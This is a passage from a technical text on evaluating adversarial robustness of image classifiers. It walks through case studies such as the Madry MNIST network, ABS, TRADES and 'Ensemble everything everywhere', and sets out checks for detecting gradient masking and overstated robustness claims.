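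An evaluator who runs the model on their own machine is limited only by computing time and has little reason to stop at the 10,000 or 25,000 queries customary in papers. HopSkipJump, for example, was still improving on ImageNet at 25,000. Plotting broken images against queries shows whether more queries would help. If the curve has levelled off, the remaining queries are better used on another width, another starting image or another type of attack, because the curve also levels off when a search cannot reach across a step.

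## A worked evaluation: an MNIST network that resists one norm

In the first version of their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues claimed that their MNIST network with the threshold filters kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest ℓ∞ attack, with a budget of 0.3. They also claimed that it had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 changes, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. They released the network and invited others to attack it, so several groups have since tested the same weights. The ℓ∞ claim has held up almost unchanged, but the ℓ2 claim was wrong.

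### What the first evaluation left out

The paper lists 16 attack settings for ℓ∞, all of which follow a gradient, either the network's own or a substitute model's. For ℓ2, it reports only accuracy under PGD at a range of budgets.

An ℓ2 budget of 4.5 lets an attacker turn 20 black pixels white, enough to draw a new stroke. Mądry and colleagues printed some of the changed images and remarked that changes this large could confuse even a person. That was a warning sign, because if some permitted changes alter what a person reads, no model should keep high accuracy against all of them. A model that seems to do so was probably tested with a weak attack.

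Contrary evidence appeared within months. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the ℓ∞ limit of the public challenge. They computed adversarial examples for 1,000 test images on three undefended networks of the same design, then tried them on the released network. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, at one setting, fooled it on 71.3% of images with changes of average ℓ2 length 3.7. A variant called EAD, which also penalises the ℓ1 size of the change, fooled it on 94.5% with an average length of 4.2. Both averages are below 4.5, so these results are hard to reconcile with good accuracy at that budget, although some individual changes may have been longer. Sharma and Chen instead took the results to show that ℓ∞ alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is.

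### Eleven attacks on the same network

Schott and colleagues made the first broad comparison. For each attack, they recorded the smallest successful change to every image, then reported the median size of these changes and the accuracy at a fixed budget, which was 1.5 for ℓ2. The median counts images the model already gets wrong as 0 and failed attacks as infinite, so it is the size of change at which accuracy falls to 50%. The table gives both measures for the released network, an undefended network, and a network that binarises its input. For the binarised network, PGD used straight-through gradients.

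| ℓ2 attack | Undefended | Trained against ℓ∞ | Binarised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% | 1.0 / 11% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 1.1 / 37% | 3.4 / 88% | ∞ / 50% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 1.3 / 30% | 5.1 / 90% | 0.9 / 5% |
| Transfer attacks | 1.1 / 14% | 3.7 / 94% | 1.4 / 38% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 / 91% | 1.9 / 71% | 1.9 / 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% | 3.3 / 84% |
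| All ℓ2 attacks, best per image | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.9 / 3% |

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the model as linear and moves to the nearest point where the approximation's predicted class changes. The last row also includes attacks that the table doesn't list, such as single gradient steps and random noise.

On the ℓ∞-trained network, PGD had a median distance of 4.8, which agrees with the original report of good accuracy at 4.5. The original evaluation therefore ran PGD competently, but its mistake was relying on it. The Boundary Attack's median distance was less than a third of PGD's. Even the Pointwise Attack, which doesn't try to minimise ℓ2 length, beat every gradient-based attack at a budget of 1.5. Without these two attacks, an evaluator would have reported accuracy in the high eighties instead of 35%.

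In ℓ0, the network did worse than the undefended one. With at most 12 changed pixels, ten runs of the Pointwise Attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 19% for the undefended network. The median number of changed pixels was 4, compared with 9 for the undefended network. Random salt-and-pepper noise alone reduced its accuracy to 56%, while the undefended network kept 91%. A likely reason is that each large filter takes input from one pixel at a time, so a single stray white pixel produces a full response.

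The ℓ∞ result held up. At a budget of 0.3, Schott and colleagues measured 88% accuracy under all their ℓ∞ attacks together, and they cite 88.79% from a specialised attack by Zheng and colleagues. Both are close to the original 89.3%. But the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.34, so raising the budget by only 0.04 cut accuracy from 88% to 50%. The training recipe also failed at a larger budget. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, it reached only 11.35% accuracy even on unchanged images, which is what a model gets by answering "1" every time.

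### Why estimated gradients did not help

Estimating the gradient from the model's scores reduced PGD's median distance on the ℓ∞-trained network from 4.8 to 3.4, but accuracy at a distance of 1.5 stayed at 88%. Schott and colleagues got this result after trying several finite-difference widths, and NES did no better.

A width below 0.3 misses the step in the loss, and a larger width that detects it may still not be enough. For example, with a width of 0.5 and the slopes that Tramèr and Boneh read from the released network, raising a black pixel to 0.5 increases the total output of the large filters by 0.39, a slope of 0.78. Darkening a white pixel to 0.5 lowers the total by 1.23, a slope of about 2.5. If the loss depends equally on all this output, the attack still changes stroke pixels about three times as much as background pixels.

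The ℓ2 step then divides its budget among all of them. With 100 white pixels and 500 black ones, a step of length 1.5 moves each black pixel by about 0.04. The estimated gradient correctly marks the background as useful, but the step leaves every background pixel below the threshold of 0.3. To cross the threshold with a step of that length, the attack would have to concentrate on fewer than 25 black pixels. At a length of 3.4 it could lift as many as 128 past the threshold, which may be why estimated gradients began to help only at larger distances. This explanation is calculated from the weights, and nobody has tested it. One test would be to restrict each step to the few pixels with the largest estimated slopes.

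### A network on which the Boundary Attack fails

The attacks rank in the opposite order on the binarised network. At a budget of 1.5, its accuracy was 11% under PGD with straight-through gradients and 84% under the Boundary Attack. Using only the Boundary Attack, which had revealed the weakness of the ℓ∞-trained network, would have made the binarised network look robust, but its accuracy under all attacks together was 3%.

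The shape of the loss suggests a cause for this failure, which Schott and colleagues do not explain. The network's output depends only on which pixels are above 0.5, so the shortest adversarial changes leave each changed pixel exactly at that threshold. If ten black pixels all have to count as white and each is barely above 0.5, a small random step keeps all ten above the threshold only about once in a thousand tries. The Boundary Attack proposes random steps in every pixel at once, so it probably stalls well before it reaches the shortest change.

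The distances fit this account. Because Schott and colleagues shrank the changes after each attack, flipping a fully black or white pixel takes a change of only 0.5. At that size, the Boundary Attack's median distance of 3.3 corresponds to 44 flipped pixels, and the best attacks' 0.9 to only three. The best attacks probably flip more than three, because a grey pixel at 0.4 needs a change of only 0.1, and the edges of strokes have many such pixels. Attacks that use straight-through gradients can find these pixels because the gradients give every pixel a slope.

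Estimated gradients gave mixed results here too. DeepFool used them to reduce accuracy to 5%, while PGD reduced it only to 50%. Both attacks used the same kind of estimate, so how an attack uses a gradient to choose its step can matter more than how the gradient was obtained.

### A retrained copy and a gap of 64 points

The behavior of a single released network could be a fluke of one training run. Tramèr and Boneh trained a new network of the same design against ℓ∞ PGD and attacked it on 1,000 test images. Their gradient-based attacks ran for 100 steps from each of 40 starting points. For ℓ1 they used SLIDE, their variant of PGD that changes only the pixels with the largest derivatives at each step.

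| Norm and budget | Gradient-based attack | Decision-based attack | All attacks in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PGD: 91.1% | Boundary Attack++: 98.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ1, 10 | SLIDE: 66.9% | Pointwise Attack: 15.0% | 12.1% |
| ℓ2, 2 | PGD: 78.1% | Boundary Attack: 14.0% | 11.3% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack left 78.4% accuracy in ℓ2, so two different gradient-based attacks gave similar figures that were nearly seven times too high. On an undefended network, PGD was the better attack, leaving 11.0% accuracy compared with 31.0% for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack therefore did better on the ℓ∞-trained network because of a property of that network, not because it is a better attack in general.

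The 64.1-point gap in ℓ2 cannot be due to chance. Of the 1,000 images, 781 survived PGD and 140 survived the Boundary Attack. PGD therefore failed on at least 641 images for which the Boundary Attack found an adversarial example within the same budget. This conclusion needs no statistical test, because anyone can check each example by running it through the network.

Sampling error matters only for predicting the gap on other test images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 points for PGD and 1.1 for the Boundary Attack. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.3² + 1.1²), or 1.7 points, and the gap is more than 35 times as large. The errors are not quite independent, because both attacks used the same images. But of the 140 images that survived the Boundary Attack, 113 survived every ℓ2 attack, so at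 most 27 can have failed to survive PGD. With that limit, the standard error is still between 1.5 and 1.7 points.

PGD also ranked the networks in the wrong order. Under PGD alone, the copy kept 78.1% accuracy and the network trained against ℓ2 attacks kept 74.7%. Under all ℓ2 attacks together, the copy's accuracy fell to 11.3%, while the ℓ2-trained network kept 71.8%.

The same weakness appeared in a third training run. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept 18.2% accuracy under the Boundary Attack. Its table lists this figure beside the 2018 results for a budget of 1.5.

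### The figure keeps falling, and the claim changes

The 35% from 2018 was itself an upper bound. Croce and colleagues attacked the released network on 500 images using their own method, which starts from images of other classes and searches through the network's linear regions. They compared this method with PGD from one random starting point, PGD from 10,000 random starting points, and a long run of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

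| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Linear-region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 1.5, the new figure is nine points below the 35% from eleven kinds of attack combined. With 500 images, the margin of error is about four points either way, so most of that drop is probably real. At a budget of 3.0, two-thirds of the original 4.5, the network's robust accuracy on these images was zero.

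Many restarts do help PGD, and the 0.3 threshold explains why they help most at a length of 3. A random start of that length pushes one or two black pixels past the threshold on average, and 10,000 starts try many different pixels. At a length of 1.5, even 10,000 starts would usually push no fully black pixel past it. The smaller gain at that budget, from 88.6% to 74.8%, must have another cause, perhaps grey pixels that begin closer to the threshold.

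The same experiment includes a control, an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks. At a budget of 2, PGD with 10,000 starts left 67.2% accuracy and the linear-region search left 68.0%. The two attacks work about equally well when the network's gradient isn't masked, so a badly configured PGD doesn't explain the 50-point disagreement on the ℓ∞-trained network.

The network's creators corrected the ℓ2 claim in a later revision of their paper. They ran the Boundary Attack for 2,000 steps alongside PGD and concluded that PGD significantly overestimates the network's ℓ2 robustness, potentially because the threshold filters mask the gradient. They also reversed their reading of the printed examples, now considering it unlikely that the network was as robust as PGD suggested, because changes of length 4.5 could alter an image's true label. In the first version's conclusion, they had claimed that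 the MNIST networks were highly accurate against powerful adversaries in general, but in the revision they limited this claim to ℓ∞-bounded adversaries.

The revision keeps part of the ℓ2 claim in a weaker form, that the ℓ∞-trained network still resists ℓ2 attacks better than an ordinary one. The linear-region results support this at small budgets, with 25.8% against 7.8% at a budget of 1.5. At 2.0, the figures are 3.2% and 0.2%, so the advantage has little practical value.

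### Did the network overfit?

Schott and colleagues wrote that the defence "overfits" on the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that the ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes needed to fool the defended network were as small as for undefended networks. Tramèr and Boneh called this "somewhat unfair", because the network was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and does so.

Tramèr and Boneh added that the trade-off may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simplified task with two labels. Each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many faint features that together also reveal it. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse all the faint features, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the strong one. An input of one class with its faint features reversed then looks just like an input of the other class with its strong feature reversed. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Its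 accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and raising one lowers the other. They cautioned that such simple distributions need not reflect real data, so the proof doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable on MNIST.

Both groups agree on the measurements but disagree about what counts as a failure. In ordinary usage, an overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. This network is not overfitted in that sense, because its ℓ∞ accuracy of about 88% was measured on test images that were not used in training. It fails on a kind of change that its training never included. The comparison with undefended networks also overstated the failure for ℓ2, where the 2018 table gives a median of 1.4 against 1.1 and accuracy of 35% against 8%. For ℓ0, the comparison if anything understated the failure.

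Schott and colleagues dropped the reference to overfitting from the abstract of their 2019 conference version. The new abstract says that the defence has lower ℓ0 robustness than undefended networks and is still highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes, which matches their data. The fair criticism of the 2017 paper is that it extended a well-tested ℓ∞ result to ℓ2 on the evidence of one attack, which is a narrower charge than overfitting.

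Schott and colleagues' related criticism, that simple binarisation achieves much the same ℓ∞ robustness as adversarial training, holds up only in part. The two networks have the same median ℓ∞ distance, 0.34, but at the budget of 0.3 the binarised network kept 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 88%.

### A generative model with its own uncertainties

Schott and colleagues proposed an alternative, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which classifies an image by trying to recreate it. For each digit, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images of that digit from a short list of numbers, here eight. To classify a new image, the model searches for the eight numbers that make each digit's generator match the image most closely. It tries 8,000 random sets of numbers and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. Each digit's score is higher for a closer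 match and lower for an unusual set of numbers, and the model chooses the digit with the highest score. A second version, Binary ABS, first converts every pixel to black or white.

| Accuracy under all attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, budget 1.5 | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| ℓ0, budget 12 | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS is far more robust than the ℓ∞-trained network in ℓ2 and ℓ0 but has almost no ℓ∞ robustness at 0.3. Binarisation restores most of the ℓ∞ robustness but removes much of the ℓ2 robustness, because a change of at most 0.5 is then enough to flip a pixel.

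The search inside the model prevents an attacker from computing its gradient in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They used estimated gradients, transfer attacks and decision-based attacks, and designed a new attack, Latent Descent, around the model's structure. At each step, Latent Descent moves the image 1% of the way towards the model's best recreation of the most likely wrong digit. Once the label changes, two binary searches reduce the size of the change to the image.

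In ℓ2, Latent Descent was weaker than both the Boundary Attack and DeepFool with estimated gradients. It left ABS with 85% accuracy, while the other two each left 83%. Binary ABS kept 97% accuracy under Latent Descent, 91% under the Boundary Attack and 41% under DeepFool. Knowledge of a model's design therefore does not guarantee a strong attack. An evaluation of Binary ABS that used only Latent Descent and the Boundary Attack would have overstated its ℓ2 accuracy by about 50 points.

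ABS also comes with an estimated lower bound. A change of length ε can move an image at most ε further from its recreation as the true digit, and at most ε closer to any recreation as another digit. Ignoring the penalty for unusual settings, let a be the distance to the true digit's recreation and d the distance to the nearest recreation as any other digit. The label is then safe as long as a + ε < d − ε, or

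ε < (d − a)/2.

If a is 4 and d is 5.4, no change shorter than 0.7 can alter the answer. The average bound over the test set was 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. The bound is proven only if the search for d finds the true minimum. Schott and colleagues thought it very nearly does, because the space of eight numbers being searched is small and smooth.

They released the trained model and invited independent attacks, but later papers mostly repeated their numbers. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* copied the ABS results into its tables without running new attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, summarises the results and expresses doubt that the method can scale to datasets with many classes. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unchanged images correctly, which gave other groups little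 reason to pursue it. The evidence for the 80% accuracy in ℓ2 therefore still comes mainly from the original 2018 attacks. Those attacks reached a median distance of 2.3, while the average lower bound is 0.69, so a stronger attack could reduce the median considerably without contradicting the bound.

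## Comparing attack results to detect false robustness

The evidence of false robustness in the MNIST network was that the Boundary Attack broke hundreds of images on which PGD had failed with the same budget. Similar comparisons work on any model. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues described patterns that attack results should follow when a model's gradient is informative. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) collects seven of these patterns, which reduce to five checks. All the attacks should use the same test images, norm and budget, and the evaluator should record which images each attack breaks.

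1. Run FGSM, then PGD. PGD should leave the lower accuracy. If it doesn't, its step size or its code is probably wrong, or the loss is so rough that small steps get stuck.
2. Compute examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. The direct white-box attack should do better. If it doesn't, the target's own gradient is a worse guide than another model's.
3. Run a gradient-free attack. It should do no better than the gradient-based one. If it does, the gradient-based attack has missed examples.
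4. Keep doubling the number of attack steps. Accuracy should fall and then level off. A rise means that the attack is faulty.
5. Raise the budget in stages until the attacker may change the image without limit. Accuracy should fall steadily to zero. If it rises, stalls or stops above zero, the attack is probably failing.

### How the checks can mislead

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran most of these comparisons on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows percentage accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless the heading gives another. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD; FAB, a gradient-based search for the smallest adversarial change; and Square Attack. All the figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

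| Network | Unchanged images | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on PGD examples, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 41.0 | 0 |
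| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

Every network in the table passes the first check, including those with masked gradients. The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than on unchanged images, yet PGD breaks it completely. Gomes therefore treats a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as a further warning sign. But the undefended ResNet-18 has a gap of 43 points even though it has no robustness to overstate. The gap is a good reason not to report FGSM accuracy, but it is much less informative about a network already attacked with PGD.

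Good substitutes are hard to find, so passing the second check is weak evidence, and failing it is more informative. Boenisch and colleagues trained MNIST networks with differential privacy, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to them to limit what a network reveals about any single training image. PGD could not fully break two of these networks, but those two were among the most vulnerable to examples computed on other networks.

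The fourth check tests the attack software as much as the model. If an attack keeps the best point it has found, a longer run along the same path can't do worse. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point instead, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A curve that levels off as steps increase is harder to interpret. On the two private networks, PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps, as it would if it had converged against a robust model.

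The fifth check uses two facts that exposed the faulty attack on the ballot reader. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, and an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. Adversarial Interpolation still has 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, so PGD is failing on it. Feature Scatter passes this check, even though AutoAttack lowers its accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%, 28.5 points below its accuracy under PGD.

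A model with masked gradients can still pass the test of whether an unlimited attack always succeeds, because such an attack can make changes too large for a limited one. Boenisch and colleagues chose privacy settings to mask the gradients of three networks, and an unlimited Carlini–Wagner attack still fooled all three on every image. Several of the attack's examples were entirely black, so it had erased the digit. It could probably do the same to the MNIST network with threshold filters, since fading white strokes doesn't require raising any black pixel above a threshold.

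How fast accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows is more useful than where it ends up. When Gomes doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by 6 points on Feature Scatter and 3.5 on Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 26 to 34 points on nine other published defences. A slow fall can reflect real robustness, though. A network trained for a certain budget may stay accurate until the attacker exceeds it, as the MNIST network did in ℓ∞ at 0.3.

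### What a gradient-free attack proves when it wins or loses

Suppose a gradient-based attack leaves accuracy g and a gradient-free attack leaves accuracy f on the same images. Let m be the share of images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Then

max(0, g − f) ≤ m ≤ min(g, 1 − f).

If the model's accuracy on the same images is lower under the gradient-free attack than under the gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack missed some adversarial examples. Anyone can confirm this by running those examples through the model. If accuracy is higher under the gradient-free attack, the two accuracies don't show whether the gradient-based attack missed any. The gradient-free attack may still have broken some images that the other did not, and an image-by-image record would show which ones. Both attacks may also have missed the same examples.

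Gomes's results include both problems. SPSA left the gradient-clipped network with 41.0% accuracy and PGD left it with 11.5%, so the network passes the third check, even though AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. On Feature Scatter, the accuracies under SPSA and PGD were within half a point of each other, and both were about 28 points too high.

When a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack must have missed something. The cause may be masking or just too few steps, so the evaluator should rerun the gradient-based attack with more steps and restarts before concluding that the model masks its gradients. Both attacks also have to use the same norm. Boenisch and colleagues compare an ℓ2 Boundary Attack with ℓ∞ PGD, which cannot prove that PGD missed anything, because a change of ℓ2 length 1 may be far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their results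 within ℓ2 are better evidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool one of the deliberately masked networks on every image than to fool an ordinary network (1.82 against 1.20). But the Boundary Attack, limited to changes of length 1, fooled the masked network on 82.7% of images and the ordinary one on only 19.1%.

### A losing attack as evidence: kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to each training image, are more robust than ordinary neural networks. To rule out masking, Yadav and colleagues attacked their models with both SPSA and PGD. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, and they take this to confirm that no masking is present.

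One of their own results shows that this inference is weak. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the MNIST format, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel kept 58.86% accuracy under SPSA at a budget of 40/255 and 3.89% under PGD. SPSA therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 54.97% of the images. Since SPSA misses so many examples that PGD can find, its failure to find others is not evidence that none exist.

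SPSA was weak because of its settings. It used 16 random directions per iteration, or 32 for kernel logistic regression, whereas Uesato and colleagues used a batch of 8,192. For a smooth loss on a 784-pixel image, 16 directions give a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.14. The probes also shifted each pixel by at most 0.001, so they could not detect steps in the loss that required a larger shift.

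For this support vector machine, a better argument is that PGD left only 3.89% of images unbroken, so masking can hide adversarial examples for at most that share of images at that budget. This argument doesn't apply to the models that PGD fails to break, and the paper's main claim depends on those models. Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. That may be real robustness, but it needs to be tested with Square Attack, a much larger SPSA batch, and a margin loss, since all the white-box attacks on the image models maximised cross-entropy.

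In the exception that Yadav and colleagues report, the gradient-free attack SPSA beat the gradient-based attack PGD, which is conclusive evidence that PGD overstated the model's robustness. The model was a random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine by passing weighted sums of the pixels through waves of random frequency. With frequencies drawn for the Laplacian kernel, it kept 84.62% accuracy on KMNIST at 8/255 under PGD but 30.12% under SPSA. The fifth check would also have raised suspicion, because accuracy under PGD was still 59.37% when the budget was nearly seven times as large.

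Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to a few extremely high frequencies. A ripple a·cos(wx) in the loss has a slope of up to a·w, so a tiny ripple can dominate the gradient if w is large enough. A two-sided difference with width α gives

−a · sin(wx) · sin(wα) / α,

which never exceeds a/α in size. Take a ripple of height 0.01 with a frequency of 100,000. Its slope reaches 1,000, but with α = 0.001 it adds at most 10 to the difference. Even a weak SPSA attack can thus beat PGD on such a model.

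### Ruling out masking without query-based attacks: a spiking detector

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, studied spiking networks that draw labelled boxes around the objects in a photograph. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. Their attack lowers the detector's total confidence, which normally makes the boxes disappear. On one detector, EMS-YOLO, ten PGD steps at 8/255 removed only 29% of the boxes, but nearly all the remaining ones were wrong, and the score fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

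A stronger attack, 100 steps of Auto-PGD, left a slightly higher score of 0.056. This looks like a breach of the fourth check, and Kang and Baek ask whether masked gradients are responsible. They reject the idea on three grounds:

- *Transfer attacks had almost no effect.* This is a losing attack again. The other detectors may simply have been too different from EMS-YOLO.
- *An attack aimed at the neurons' membrane potentials worked only on EMS-YOLO.* It increased the loss of accuracy from 92.0% to 94.4%, which is about 0.013 on the score. The score on unchanged images varied by up to 0.03 between runs, so the effect may be noise. Even a real effect would show only that the gradient contains some information, which is also true of many masked models.
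- *More steps removed more boxes.* The attack was therefore making progress on its own loss, but this doesn't show that it got close to the best possible result.

A simpler explanation for the apparent breach is that the attack minimises confidence rather than accuracy. A better optimiser may therefore remove more boxes and still leave a slightly higher accuracy score. The difference of 0.014 is also small compared with the variation between runs.

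The fifth check reveals a more serious problem, because PGD removed fewer boxes as its budget grew. The share removed fell from 75.4% at 2/255 to 72.2% at 4/255 and 29.0% at 8/255. In ℓ2, it fell from 89.6% to 62.0% as the budget tripled. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the larger attack seems to have missed points that the smaller one found. The attack minimises a loss that is not quite the number of boxes, so the evaluator should compare that loss at the two budgets. If the loss is higher at 8/255, restarting the larger attack from the smaller attack's result would immediately lower it.

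Kang and Baek's central claim is that keeping wrong boxes is a property of the detector. They measure this pattern by subtracting the percentage of boxes lost from the percentage of accuracy lost. The difference was 63.0 after ten PGD steps, 5.6 after 100 and 0.4 under Auto-PGD, so the pattern may mostly reflect a search that had not finished. The detector is certainly vulnerable, since only ten PGD steps ruined its accuracy. Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks to future work, and a random search that lowers the same confidence score would be a good first one to try.

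### A defence whose loss was full of spikes

The checks worked well on "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them from several layers of one network, and combines the results with a rule called CrossMax. For each label, CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores and keeps one of the highest (the third highest in the released code). Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also showed that attacks with no budget limit produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which many people take as a sign that a model's gradients are sound.

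Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code. They plotted the loss along two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example, and found a surface covered in tall spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many random draws also removed the largest spikes.

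They then built up an attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
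| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest early gain on CIFAR-10 came from examples computed on a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' scores. These worked better on the real defence than examples computed on the defence itself, which violates the second check. The third check would not have revealed the problem. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and the full package still left accuracy at 61.8%, so Square Attack alone can't have lowered it further.

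In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes could be many times too large. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to test them on the original defence. Any evaluator who relies on a successful attack should do the same, because examples outside the budget don't show that the defence fails within it.

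### Training runs that mask their gradients by chance

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found masking in TRADES, a widely used training method. It trains a network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. A constant β sets the weight of the second goal. Li and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed, and got two kinds of result.

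| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Someone choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is only half as robust as the other. Its accuracy is 16.6 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD. Square Attack matches ten-step PGD even in the regular run, so Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable only if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points higher than its Square Attack accuracy.

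By that rule, seven of ten runs were unstable at β = 3 with a batch size of 256. All ten were unstable with a batch size of 128, and none with 512. At β = 1, every CIFAR-100 run was unstable at each of these sizes, while at β = 6 at most one in ten was. Larger learning rates also made instability more common. A single training run can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is.

To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the gradient says an attack could go. For an ℓ∞ attack that has moved an image x to x′, with gradient g at x′, it is

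FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩,

where the last term multiplies each pixel's change by its derivative and adds up the results. Suppose ε is 0.03, two pixels have derivatives of 2 and −1, and the attack has raised both by 0.03. The first term is 0.09 and the second 0.03, so FOSC is 0.06. That is the gain the gradient predicts from moving the second pixel to the other end of its range. In one unstable run, FOSC shot up at epoch 102 while PGD accuracy barely moved. Li and colleagues also measured how well the gradient's signs agreed between different steps of the attack, and this agreement collapsed at the same time. The loss surface of an unstable network was jagged.

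Some runs recovered on their own. In one, FOSC dropped almost to zero at epoch 142, while accuracy on the unchanged training images dipped briefly. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC had exceeded a limit in the previous epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs.

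FOSC detects rough loss surfaces but not flat ones, which matters for models whose loss has steps. When an attack is stuck on a flat stretch in front of a step, the gradient is zero, so FOSC is also zero and the attack appears to have converged perfectly.

### Putting a number on masking

Gomes looked for measures that take less computation than a strong attack and show how severe the masking is. The two that worked best were the cosine between the changes that FGSM and PGD make, and PGD collinearity, which is the average cosine between the total changes after successive PGD steps. Both are close to 1 if the first gradient already points in a good direction. A third measure compares the true score of the predicted label after a change with the score predicted by a linear approximation, and a fourth is the average length of the gradient.

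At 8/255, the FGSM–PGD cosine was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for the one trained on FGSM examples. Among the published defences, it was 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, and between 0.65 and 0.77 for the other nine. The measure separates the two suspect defences from the rest without using a gradient-free attack.

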